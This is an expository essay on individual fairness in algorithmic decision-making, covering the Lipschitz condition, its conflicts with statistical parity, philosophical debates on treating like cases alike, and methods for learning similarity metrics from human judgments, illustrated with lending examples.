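Suppose the population in Dwork and colleagues' example of the hostile advertisement is 1,000. The low-scoring cluster then contains 90 of the protected group's 100 members and 90 of the other 900 people, and everyone else is in the high-scoring cluster. If the distance between people is 1 across clusters and 0 within a cluster, the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8.

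The rule then permits a lender to show a good loan offer to the whole high cluster and a worse one to the whole low cluster. Only 10% of the protected group see the good offer, compared with 90% of everyone else. According to the paper, this seems fair at first because the people more able to repay see the better offer.

A regulator might respond by requiring statistical parity as well. Let p be the chance of seeing the good offer in the low cluster and q the chance in the high cluster. Parity requires

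0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q

which is true only if p = q. Everyone must have the same chance of seeing the good offer, so the lender can't use credit scores at all! Dwork and colleagues describe this as the space collapsing and leaving only trivial solutions.

Later work shows that the conflict extends beyond their example. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) consider models whose predictions differ between groups. Suppose a lender wants to equalise the predictions after training the model, while changing them as little as possible. The adjustment has to depend on group membership, so some people in different groups with identical records and original predictions will receive different results. They are at distance 0, so this breaks the Lipschitz condition.

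In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) exclude trivial solutions, such as giving everyone the same score, and study the most accurate adjustment of a model's predictions that achieves parity. Under mild assumptions, they prove that this adjustment violates the Lipschitz condition unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. Every optimal compromise that accepts partial parity in exchange for accuracy also violates the condition.

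A looser version of individual fairness leaves more room to equalize approval rates between groups. It requires only that people within some small distance of each other receive results that differ by less than a fixed amount. If a lender approves 52% of group A and 68% of group B, it can approve 60% of each by adding 8 percentage points to every group A applicant's chance and subtracting 8 from every group B applicant's. Applicants from different groups with the same score then have chances that differ by 16 points. The Lipschitz condition forbids this, but a looser rule that lets very similar people differ by up to 20 points would allow it.

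### Fair affirmative action

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring statistical parity and keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxing it between groups. They call this fair affirmative action and argue that it also makes sense when a regulator has better information about distances within groups than between them.

The method first assigns each member of the protected group a lottery over one or more people outside it. These assignments must cover the other group evenly, keep the total distance as small as possible and give similar lotteries to similar members of the protected group. The method then solves the original linear program for the other group alone, and each member of the protected group receives the average treatment of the people in her lottery.

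In the population of 1,000, the ten high-scoring members of the protected group are matched with high scorers outside it. The 90 low-scoring members are matched by lottery, each with a 1/9 chance of a low-scoring counterpart and an 8/9 chance of a high-scoring one, so that the matches cover the other group evenly. Suppose the lender shows the good offer to all the high scorers outside the protected group and none of the low scorers outside it, and shows each protected member the same offer as their counterpart. The protected group's high scorers then always see the good offer and its low scorers see it 89% of the time, so the overall rate is 90% in both groups.

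A low scorer outside the protected group never sees it, though, and he has a clear complaint under the original rule because he is at distance 0 from people who see it 89% of the time. Dwork and colleagues proved that the worst between-group violation for each member of the protected group, averaged over those members, is no larger than the average distance in the matching. In this example, both are 0.8.

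The matching prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy by pairing the best candidates with the best counterparts. If a regulator instead required parity and dropped the condition between groups, the lender could show the bad offer to the protected group's ten best candidates and the good offer to the other 90. Its rate for the protected group would still be exactly 90%, and it would satisfy the condition within each group because the clusters are at distance 1.

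The lender's preferences about the protected group still count in the second step, which adds the loss assigned to each person's treatment to the losses for her counterparts. A regulator can drop the person's own loss from the sum so that those preferences no longer count. Dwork and colleagues suggest this might suit a lender that knows little about the group and asks for the change, or a group with a special legal status because of past discrimination. They leave open how to help several groups that overlap, which is a serious gap if a regulator wants to protect both Black applicants and poor ones.

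*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes the remedy as sacrificing individual fairness across groups to keep it within them. It also reports an experiment by Zhou on Adult, a widely used dataset of US census records, using a tool that alters data to make outcomes more equal between groups. Individual fairness was more likely to suffer when the Earthmover distance between the groups was large, and when that distance came from a difference in their averages rather than in their spread.

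Dwork and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to search for a new metric that stays as close as possible to the old one but makes the Earthmover distance between the groups small. They connect this to one argument for affirmative action, that a metric may miss potential that people could not develop because they lacked resources. On this view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the other group, even if their current scores are lower. This makes it natural to adjust the distances between groups and leave those within each group unchanged.

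Lowering the location weight w is a cruder change because it also affects people within the same group. In the two-district population with equal scores, reducing w from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the largest permitted gap from 30 points to 6.

Both remedies can lead a lender to make the same decisions. A lender that relaxes the rule admits that it treats some similar people differently, instead of changing the metric and denying that they were similar.

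### Gerrymandering a fair model

The theorem limits the gap between groups, but a lender may still have a lot of freedom below that limit. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proved that someone can make a model worse by another measure, such as statistical parity, without violating individual fairness. He considers models that give people scores, before a cut-off turns those scores into decisions. A model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition still satisfies it after any adjustment that never moves two scores further apart.

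One such adjustment narrows the gap between high and low scores. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each. Exactly 0.5 is the score of 50 Bs and 10 As, 30 people in each group have higher scores, and everyone else is below 0.4. The lender lowers every score of 0.5 or more by 0.1. This moves no two people further apart, so the model still satisfies the rule. But it affects 80 Bs and only 40 As, so the average score falls by 0.08 in group B and 0.04 in group A.

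Another adjustment folds the scale, which reverses the order of people in one range. If the lender folds the range from 0.5 to 0.6, a score of 0.5 stays the same, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.4, and every score above 0.6 falls by 0.2. Someone who scored 0.6 was 0.1 ahead of someone who scored 0.5 and is now 0.1 behind. If one group is concentrated in that range, more of its members change places, and a lender that picks the top scorers may choose the wrong people. Räz points out that this can create a self-fulfilling prophecy, one of the practices the rule was supposed to prevent.

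He suspects squeezing may be harder to catch. It never puts a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one, so checking the order of the scores would not reveal it. A lender might also do it without meaning harm, for example when it normalises scores or sorts people into risk bands.

If the metric counts only scores, squeezing and folding can separate the two groups' average outcomes only when the groups' scores are distributed differently. Both methods also hurt members of the other group whose scores fall in the affected range. The Earthmover distance still limits the gap between the averages, because the altered model obeys the rule.

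Räz also describes gerrymandering through the metric itself. Suppose a metric puts two people at distance 0 if their records are identical and at distance 1 otherwise. If the records include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, a photograph or a DNA sequence, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else. Every possible classifier then satisfies individual fairness, including one that refuses all Bs.

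Exact addresses can have nearly the same effect. If every home is its own zone and no A lives with a B, the dissimilarity index is 1, and the largest permitted gap equals the location weight. With a weight of 1, a lender could approve every A and no B.

Räz's argument depends on how much weight the metric gives to features that distinguish one individual from another, and does not require the all-or-nothing distances.

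Räz considers a rule that ignores people's features and requires only that people with the same true chance of repaying receive the same prediction. He shows that the rule becomes weak if the data are very detailed, because few people will have exactly the same chance. If one applicant has a 91.3% chance of repaying and her neighbour has a 91.4% chance, the rule doesn't require the lender to treat them alike. The Lipschitz condition would require the lender to treat them similarly if the metric put them at distance 0.001.

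Räz recommends combining individual fairness with a suitable group measure and, in some settings, also requiring models to preserve the order of candidates. Requiring models to preserve order would rule out folding but not squeezing. Statistical parity would rule out any adjustment that leaves the groups with different average scores. But if the groups' qualifications differ under the metric, equal rates would again conflict with treating people with the same score equally.

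## Deciding which differences between people should count

A regulator can use the Earthmover theorem to calculate how large a gap each location weight permits, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one weight to another. Someone must first decide whether living in North should count as a difference between people, and the principle of treating like cases alike may not help with that decision.

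### Is the principle empty?

In 1982 the law professor Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating like people alike is useless. His article, "The Empty Idea of Equality", started a long quarrel among legal scholars. Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out Westen's reasoning before attacking it. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in some respect, the principle would require the same treatment for everyone. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the ways that matter morally, and we need a standard for how to treat people to know which ways those are.

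But once we have a standard, we can decide how to treat each person without comparing them to anyone else. Suppose a lender charges 6% to anyone who has repaid every debt on time. It checks two borrowers' records separately and charges each of them 6%. They get the same rate, although the lender never compared them. Westen concluded that the principle of treating like people alike has no content until we supply a standard, which then makes the principle unnecessary. He thought lawyers should drop it because it leads them into mistakes.

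Only half of this criticism applies to the Lipschitz condition. Unlike Westen's standard, a similarity metric doesn't determine how anyone is treated. Once the regulator has fixed the distances, a lender still has many possible policies, and the condition isn't superfluous because it rules some of them out. But all of its moral content comes from the metric.

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious, that equality is not enough by itself. He argued that we still need it because no other concept gives us a reason to care whether people are treated differently. On this view, a borrower who learns that her neighbour pays a lower rate is entitled to an explanation from the lender. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, maintained that equality is empty because of what the word means.

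He later denied that the principle "treat likes alike" creates even a presumption in favour of equal treatment. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, illustrates the point with four children suspected of wrecking a playroom. Three are plainly guilty and go to bed without tea, but the evidence about the fourth is unclear. The parent can't use the principle to decide what to do with him without knowing whether he is like the others. So the borrower's right to an explanation doesn't follow from the principle. It is a separate moral commitment, and it seems a good one.

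Kent Greenawalt, another legal scholar, found a case where the principle itself gives someone a reason to act. Identical twins with identical backgrounds are equally to blame for a burglary. One judge gives the first twin probation, but the judge sentencing the second thinks both deserve prison. Greenawalt argued that the first twin's probation by itself gives the second judge a reason to choose probation too, even though he believes it is the wrong sentence. A loan officer is in the same position if she thinks 7% is the right rate but her colleague charged an indistinguishable applicant 6% yesterday.

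Burton's own reply is that rules and comparisons depend equally on each other. The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", but to decide whether that covers hanging the governor in effigy, a court has to ask whether the act is more like criticising him in a speech or hanging him in person. Similarly, a lender who applies the rule that interest rates should follow risk still has to decide whether falling prices in North are like a missed payment, which counts against the borrower, or like a recession, which nobody would hold against one applicant.

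Waldron thinks equality can also help people choose between standards. When Iraqi missiles were falling in 1991, Israel gave gas masks to its citizens but not to the non-citizens it governed in the occupied territories because, it said, there weren't enough. A rule that puts citizens first treats all citizens alike, but a rule that puts rescue workers or the most exposed people first also treats everyone in its favoured group alike. Westen would say that we just have to pick one. Waldron replies that a government owes equal concern to everyone it rules. Rescue workers help people who have no mask, so everybody gets something from a rule that favours them, whereas non-citizens get nothing from the citizens-first rule. Equal concern therefore excludes the citizens-first rule, though it doesn't settle which of the other two is better.

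Waldron mentions a further test in a footnote. The only red-haired guest at a party announces that redheads should get extra cake, and nobody believes he would say so if his hair were brown. A lender that counts falling prices against North can face the same suspicion. It can answer by counting them against every other district where prices fall as fast, including those where only group A lives. A regulator can check this only if the lender has stated its reason in advance. Consistency and stated reasons expose a metric built to get a particular result, though they won't produce a metric themselves.

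### The qualities behind the data

Suppose a regulator has decided that lenders should compare applicants by their ability and willingness to repay. An applicant's file contains late payments, account balances and perhaps an address, but no direct record of either quality. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, call the qualities a decision is meant to be based on the "construct space" and the data recorded about them the "observed space". Their main example is a college that wants students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but has only a questionnaire on which applicants rate themselves.

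Two people can have similar real qualities but look very different in the data, or the reverse. The differences in their real qualities are what matter morally, but a computer can enforce the Lipschitz condition only on the data. A decision-maker therefore has to assume how the data relate to those qualities, and Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions.

The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that the distances between people in the data differ from the distances between their real qualities by at most a small error. If so, enforcing individual fairness on the data also enforces it for the real qualities, with the errors added together. For example, if the data misstate any distance by at most 0.02 and the decision procedure adds an error of at most 0.03, two people whose real distance is 0.1 receive treatment that differs by at most 0.15.

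The other assumption is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, so the Earthmover distance between them is close to 0. Under this assumption, any larger distance in the data is a distortion. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when data distort the differences between groups more than those within them, and they cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college admissions test, work differently for African American students. They prove that a procedure that treats groups equally does not discriminate between them if the assumption is true. If it is false, the same procedure is unfair to the better-qualified group.

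The lender approved 52% of As and 68% of Bs, in line with their repayment scores. That 16-point gap reflects a real difference between the groups under the first assumption, but is entirely an error under the second.

Data probably can't settle which is right, because the test would require measuring qualities that nobody can observe. Even in lending, where the lender eventually finds out who repaid, the records can mislead. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines a bank whose clerks have been more lenient with men who miss a deadline. Its records would show women repaying late more often, even if men and women behaved identically. A bank that takes such records at face value is also making an assumption. Friedler and colleagues write in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2021), a later version of their work, that accepting training data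 as given implies that the data contain no structural bias.

"We're all equal" also has a weaker reading: the groups may really differ, but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from something outside their members' control. Friedler and colleagues give the quality of the neighbourhood school as an example. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but they depend on different evidence. If perfectly accurate test scores differed between the groups, that would refute the claim that the groups are alike underneath, but not the claim that a decision-maker should disregard differences caused by neighbourhood schools.

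### Fleisher's objections

The philosopher Will Fleisher thinks similar treatment is probably necessary for fairness in many cases. But in *What's fair about individual fairness*, he gives four reasons why it can't be the definition of fairness or the only check on a system.

Treating similar people similarly isn't enough. A bank that refuses every loan satisfies this condition, and so does a college that rejects every applicant. Fleisher adds the case of a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, whose makers raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. Every defendant has a complaint, even though none is treated worse than another. A defender of individual fairness can call this a different kind of injustice and reserve the word "fairness" for comparisons between people. Fleisher answers that a rejected student who called the college's policy unfair wouldn't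 be misusing the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats the choice of label as a dispute about terminology and covers both sorts of complaint. Under either label, a regulator needs a second rule, perhaps a minimum standard of accuracy, to protect people from a system that treats everyone equally badly.

He also objects that the people whose judgments go into a metric may share a bias. Several research groups ask human judges how similar two individuals are, or survey the public about what should count, and hope that errors cancel out across many answers. Averaging cancels random errors but not shared biases. If every judge unknowingly places residents of North 0.1 further from residents of South than they should be, the average of a thousand judges is still 0.1 too high, and in the two-district population that alone permits a gap of 6 percentage points.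 The best reply is to use statistical parity as a second check, since a bias that nobody notices in a single comparison may show up in the totals. Parity doesn't show whether a gap comes from bias or from a real difference, so the regulator would still have to investigate.

The deepest objection is that the metric depends on moral judgments somebody has to make first. Fleisher compares two universities. One trains a model on its past decisions, and the model learns to prefer white applicants. It predicts success very well, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, partly because they have had less access to test preparation, and its model learns to admit more of them. Under its metric, a Black applicant with 1250 might be close to a white applicant with 1400. Both models use race, and someone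 could write a metric that makes either of them individually fair, so the idea of similarity doesn't explain why one is worse.

This is Westen's argument again, and the reply resembles Greenawalt's. People can use a metric to record moral judgments they have already made, and the Lipschitz condition then identifies decisions that conflict with those judgments. If a regulator has decided that family wealth shouldn't count, a model violates the condition when it scores a rich applicant at 0.9 and an otherwise similar poorer one at 0.7. Fleisher finds this promising, but it makes individual fairness a way to apply a view of fairness that someone already holds.

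Finally, some values may not fit on one scale. Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for a charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Then it learns that Claire has retaken the test and scored 1320. The committee could reasonably remain undecided, which would be strange if the applicants had been exactly equal before, because 20 points should break a tie.

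The committee's judgments can't all be expressed as numerical distances from an ideal applicant, Alice. The committee couldn't choose between Bridget and the original Claire, so they must be equally far from Alice. It still can't choose between Bridget and the improved Claire, so they must be equally far from her too. That would put both versions of Claire at the same distance from Alice, but the improved Claire is closer.

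Fleisher suggests ranking people by similarity without numbers, but admits that this would be much cruder. His proof assumes that a committee that can't choose must record equal distances. It may be better for the committee to record a range, such as 0.2 to 0.3, and a cautious regulator could enforce the lower figure. That would solve the mathematical problem, though the figure might look arbitrary. A location weight has the same weakness, because it puts a lender's interest in accurate predictions and the interests of people in North on a single scale.

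### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

According to the theorems about parity, a lender often can't equalise approval rates without treating some similar people differently. Binns argues that the principles behind group and individual fairness still don't conflict, because people choose a fairness measure based on what they believe about the differences between groups, and each belief leads to both a group measure and an individual one.

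Suppose a college believes that one group's lower test scores result from personal choices. It can use a similarity metric that leaves the scores unadjusted, or it can require calibration, a group measure under which, in each group, 70% of the students given a 70% chance of graduating do graduate, for example. Now suppose the college believes that discrimination has lowered the group's SAT scores by 100 points on average. It can treat a member of that group who scored 1500 as similar to someone else who scored 1600, or it can require statistical parity. The individual and group measures conflict when someone combines an unadjusted metric with statistical parity, and Binns argues that this amounts to holding two incompatible beliefs about the same gap.

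The theorems still hold for a fixed metric, but Binns gives the decision-maker a reason to reconsider the metric. A rejected applicant with 1590 can still object that someone with 1500 got in, but he would have to argue that the 100 points are wrong. Friedler and colleagues took a different view in 2021, writing that individual and group notions have fundamentally different goals. Binns also concedes that it is hard to establish how much of a gap comes from choice and how much from circumstance, and in practice it often comes from both.

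Adjusting a metric also raises a technical problem, because the distance between two people does not show which of them should score higher. In the population where repayment scores average 0.52 in group A and 0.68 in group B, suppose a regulator adds 0.16 to every score in group A to make up for discrimination. A lender that sets each applicant's chance of approval equal to the adjusted score now approves 68% of both groups, as the regulator hoped.

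But an A and a B with the same original score used to be at distance 0, and now they are 0.16 apart. A hostile lender can use that against the very people the regulator meant to help:

| Original score | Chance of approval in A | Chance of approval in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 58% |

This policy satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair. It approves about 36% of As and 56% of Bs, a gap of 19 percentage points. The bonus has therefore widened the permitted gap, which was 16 points under the original metric. A regulator who adjusts scores must therefore also forbid lenders from favouring applicants with lower adjusted scores over those with higher ones.

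Some people dislike group measures because they want a decision-maker to judge each person on her own merits. Binns traces this idea to a different remark of Aristotle's, that general rules can't deal correctly with every case, and he argues that individual fairness doesn't achieve such judgment either. Under individual fairness, two applicants with identical files get identical chances, even if one has just received a promotion that isn't in the file.

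### Tracking base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted event happens, such as repaying a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average predictions to match the difference between their base rates. If 52% of group A and 68% of group B repay, a model's average prediction would have to be 16 points higher for group B.

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) shows that base rate tracking is closely related to the Lipschitz condition and argues that it avoids some of the condition's conceptual problems. He also argues that group criteria are at least as good as individual ones at diagnosing bias. Both rules tie differences in treatment to differences between the people treated, but base rate tracking needs no similarity metric, so nobody has to choose how much weight to give location.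 It also accounts for the direction of those differences, so it would catch the hostile lender in the table if that lender used those percentages as its predictions.

It can also detect some of the gerrymandering Räz describes. Squeezing the scores lowered group B's average more than group A's, so if the averages tracked the base rates before, they no longer do.

Base rate tracking misses other failures, such as a court tool raising everyone's risk score equally, because the difference between groups stays the same. Calibration would reveal the change, and Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. They also prove that, outside trivial cases, no algorithm can satisfy both base rate tracking and equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in both groups.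 *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies base rate tracking to a risk tool that US courts use. It attributes to Eva the claim that the criterion is at least necessary for fairness, which leaves open whether it is sufficient.

A lender could also keep the averages right and still give its best scores to the wrong members of group B, the kind of problem that led Dwork and colleagues to individual fairness. And the criterion relies on recorded base rates, so if lenient clerks or past discrimination produced the 16-point difference, a model that tracks it will repeat it. Base rate tracking therefore seems more useful as an extra check than as a replacement for the metric, and it does not settle the choice between Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions.

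### Four readings of an address

Two applicants from the two-district population each have an 80% chance of repaying a $200,000 mortgage. They have the same income and record. One lives and is buying a home in South, and the other lives and is buying in North, where prices are falling. How far apart should they be under the similarity metric?

A lender would probably treat the address as a risk. Suppose that after a default it would recover $40,000 less from the house in North. With a 20% chance of default, the expected extra loss is $8,000, or 4% of the loan. If a distance of 1 stands for losing the whole loan (and that scale is itself a judgment), the applicants are 0.04 apart. In a population consisting only of such borrowers, the largest permitted gap would be 0.04 × 0.60, or 2.4 percentage points. For people with only a 40% chance of repaying, the same calculation gives a distance of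 0.12 and a gap of 7.2 points. Even 0.12 is far below a weight of 0.5, so a regulator can agree that location matters to a lender and still allow it only a small weight.

Which hazards count also depends on the decision. A home insurer would count floods and burglaries instead of resale prices. A university takes on no such risk, so on this reading applicants' addresses add nothing to the distance between them.

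People who read the address as a choice accept that the hazard exists, but ask who should bear it. Binns describes luck egalitarianism, on which inequalities are just if they result from free choices with foreseeable consequences, and unjust if they result from bad luck. On this view, someone who could have afforded South but bought in North for a larger garden can't object to the 0.04. The choice removes an objection to using that figure but adds nothing to the figure itself. The argument also requires that the buyer had a real alternative, which a household with few savings may not have had. Even some free choices seem to deserve protection. Critics of luck egalitarianism mention people who give up a better-paid career to help others, and someone who stays in North to look after a parent has a similar claim.

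If the address is instead a circumstance that the applicant couldn't change, the distance should be 0, even if the whole expected loss is real. The lender then has to absorb the $8,000 or spread it across its other borrowers, and a supporter of this reading should say which. Some researchers go further and propose protecting location jointly with race. In university admissions, a distance of 0 for the address may not be enough. If one applicant went to a much worse neighbourhood school, equal test scores are a sign of unequal ability or effort, and treating the two applicants as identical would ignore that.

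The last possibility is that the address reflects past discrimination. When lenders avoid a neighbourhood, as they did Black neighbourhoods, there are fewer buyers and prices tend to fall. A lender that counts falling prices against North may therefore be penalizing residents for damage that earlier lenders caused. If so, the distance for location should again be 0, and there may be a case for correcting the applicants' scores as well.

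Who should receive the correction depends on the problem it is meant to address. If the problem is a circumstance that people in North couldn't change, they all have the same claim. If it is discrimination against group B, a correction by address reaches 80 of the 100 members of group B, but it misses the 20 who live in South and also benefits 20 members of group A. A correction by group would be more accurate, but it would use the protected trait, which the law may forbid.

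Suppose the regulator corrects by address and adds 0.04 to the northern applicant's score. The two applicants are then as far apart as they were on the hazard reading, but now the northern one should have the better chance. If the regulator publishes only the distance between them, the lender can favor either applicant.

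## Building a metric from human judgments and fitting a model to it

A regulator who has decided how much an address should count has settled only one part of the similarity metric. Even the two-district population has 19,900 pairs, and in real data most pairs differ in many ways at once, so assigning every distance by hand is impractical. Researchers have developed ways to question people about a manageable number of cases, fit a formula to their answers and train a model consistent with the formula.

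### What to ask people

The obvious question is "How far apart are these two applicants, on a scale from 0 to 1?" Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, expects people to find this hard, because they rarely think in distances and may struggle to keep their numbers consistent as the questions pile up. It is easier to answer "Is Ana closer to Ben or to Cara?", which researchers call a triplet query. Her method uses many triplet queries and only a few numerical ones:

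1. Choose one applicant, say Ana, as a reference point.
2. Use triplet queries to sort everyone else by their distance from Ana.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from Ana to the first and last people on the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen error, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the lower number.
4. For any two people, subtract one's distance from Ana from the other's and ignore the sign.

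Sorting 199 people with a standard method takes at most 1,337 triplet queries. The number of numerical queries grows much more slowly than the population.

The last step never overstates a distance. If Ben is 0.3 from Ana and Cara is 0.5 from her, the method puts Ben and Cara 0.2 apart, which is the smallest their distance could be. But it can badly understate a distance. If Ben and Cara are both 0.3 from Ana, the method puts them at distance 0, though they could be as much as 0.6 apart.

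Ilvento's main insight is that underestimating distances doesn't violate individual fairness. A lender that meets the fairness constraint using distances that are too small also meets it using the true ones, although it has less freedom to distinguish between applicants. To limit that loss, she repeats the process with several reference people and keeps the largest result for each pair. If either member of a pair is within 0.05 of a reference person, the final estimate is at most 0.1 too low.

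A distance still doesn't show which of two people should be treated better, which is why a hostile lender could turn a bonus for group A against that group. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, avoid this by asking panel members whether the lender should treat Ana at least as well as Ben. A panel member can say yes, say the reverse, ask for equal treatment or ask for no constraint. Their answers don't have to be consistent with one another.

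Jung and colleagues then train a classifier directly on the answers, without building a metric. Suppose half the panel thinks a northern applicant should do at least as well as a southern one, but the classifier gives the northerner a 50% chance of approval and the southerner 80%. If the regulator tolerates differences of 10 percentage points, the excess is 20 points, and it counts at half weight because only half the panel objected. The training procedure repeatedly raises the penalty on the pairs with the worst violations and retrains, looking for the most accurate classifier that keeps the average excess below a limit. Jung and colleagues proved that the limit also holds approximately for new applicants from the same population.

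They tried this with 43 people and the data behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The participants varied widely in what they considered fair and in how much their answers conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of the conflict came from a small fraction of the constraints, so a regulator could ask a panel to reconsider those few pairs.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) requires even less human input. Experts only mark pairs of people who are equally deserving, and only for a small sample of the training data.

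Members of a panel will disagree. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests keeping the lowest distance that any judge gives. This is cautious, but it would let a single judge who thinks location is irrelevant overrule the others. If one judge puts otherwise identical applicants from North and South 0.2 apart and another puts them at 0, the result is 0. Ilvento would have the judges discuss larger disagreements. She leaves open who should choose the judges, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should pick some of them.

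### From answers to a formula

Most methods assume that the metric has a particular mathematical form, so that it also covers people the judges never saw. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ K (x − y) )

Here x and y are lists of two people's features, and K is a square table of weights. With only two features, this is easier to read. Let s be the difference in repayment score between the two people. Let z be 1 if the first lives in North and the second in South, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they live in the same district. Then

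d = √( k₁s² + 2k₁₂sz + k₂z² )

If k₁ = 1, k₁₂ = 0 and k₂ = 0.25, two people with the same score in different districts are 0.5 apart, so the location weight is 0.5. If their scores also differ by 0.4, the distance is √(0.16 + 0.25) ≈ 0.64, which is less than the 0.9 we would get by adding the two differences.

The middle weight, k₁₂, lets one feature offset another. With k₁ = 1, k₁₂ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, the formula reduces to |s + 0.1z|, so a northern applicant who scores 0.7 is at distance 0 from a southern applicant who scores 0.8. Judges who think it is harder to build a good record in North could produce a table like this without mentioning a correction.

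Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, estimate K from triplet queries alone and allow for mistakes. They assume that a judge asked whether person i is closer to j or to k chooses j with probability

1 / (1 + exp( d(i, j)² − d(i, k)² ))

This is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for analysing paired comparisons. If j and k are equally far from i, the judge is equally likely to choose either. If the squared distances differ by 3, the judge chooses the closer one 95% of the time.

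Their algorithm has two stages, the first of which produces a rough estimate. For each person i, it treats everyone else as contestants in a tournament, where whoever the judges consider farther from i wins. It uses the results to estimate everyone's squared distance from i, up to a constant. It then removes the constants and finds a table K that approximately reproduces the distances.

The second stage improves this estimate by gradient descent, which means changing K in small steps, each in the direction that makes the judges' actual answers more probable. Gradient descent can go wrong if it starts in a bad place. Olson and colleagues proved that it works well near the true K, and that the rough estimate is near enough if there are enough people. After T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant multiple of

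e^(−T) + 1/n

The first term soon becomes negligible, and after that, doubling the number of people halves the bound. The proof assumes that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance and that the judges' mistakes are random and follow the model. If the whole panel shares a stereotype, the algorithm will learn it as part of the metric, because a shared error isn't random.

In Olson and colleagues' experiments, a computer answered the triplet queries instead of human judges. The simulated datasets had 120 people with 20 features each, and the algorithm received answers for half of all possible triplets, or about 840,000. A judge who took ten seconds over each would need more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Olson and colleagues would have to show that far fewer answers are enough to support their description of triplet queries as reasonable to use in the real world.

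Olson and colleagues then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and checked them against the true one. On a measure that averages over people, the two metrics gave results within 1% of each other in all five main tests, which included real data on employment, credit card default and diabetes. But the Lipschitz condition depends on the worst pair of people. They also report the largest ratio of difference in treatment to distance for each of 14 datasets, and on this measure the two metrics disagreed by between 1% and 160%. In one simulated dataset, the largest ratio was 13.6 under the estimated metric but 26.1 under the true one. They explain that a small error in a very small distance changes the ratio a lot, but people at very small distances from each other are the ones individual fairness is most meant to protect.

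Answers to triplet queries also can't show by themselves whether two people are 0.1 or 0.2 apart, because doubling every distance would leave the right answer to every query unchanged. In the Bradley-Terry model, the scale comes from the judges' consistency, so a more consistent panel produces larger distances. The Lipschitz condition depends on the absolute size of a distance, so the regulator still has to set the scale, for example by ruling that a difference of 0.4 in repayment score counts as a distance of 0.4.

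### Learning from people already declared comparable

Sometimes people already agree that certain individuals differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, so nobody needs to question judges pair by pair. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) offers two methods that use such agreement.

FACE starts with groups of comparable people. It assumes that the members of a group differ only in irrelevant ways, so it finds the directions in which they vary most and gives those directions zero weight. EXPLORE starts with pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that people always call a pair comparable at distance 0 and do so less often as the distance grows, and it chooses the K that best fits the labels. FACE makes better use of large, clean groups. But if a group's members also differ in relevant ways,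 FACE will discard some relevant information too, so EXPLORE is safer.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both on word embeddings, lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They declared 1,200 popular baby names from New York City comparable. Each method's metric removed five of seven unwanted associations, such as the one between European-American names and pleasant words, and kept harmless ones, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words.

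A regulator could apply FACE to location by declaring people with identical records in different districts comparable. Because these people differ only by district, FACE would give location zero weight.

Mukherjee and colleagues also used a less direct approach in an experiment on census data. They fitted a model that predicts gender from a person's other features, then gave zero weight in the metric to the direction that best predicts gender. A regulator could do the same with race. If repayment scores in the two-district population have the same distribution in both groups, only the district helps to predict someone's group, so this method removes location from the metric completely.

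The result is stranger if 70% of As and 30% of Bs have the low score. Scores then help to predict group membership too, and the direction that the regulator removes is a mixture of score and district. Starting from the Mahalanobis metric with a location weight of 0.5, the distances change as follows:

| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, different districts | 0.50 | 0.30 |
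| Same district, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 in North, 0.4 in South | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 in North, 0.8 in South | 0.64 | 0.62 |

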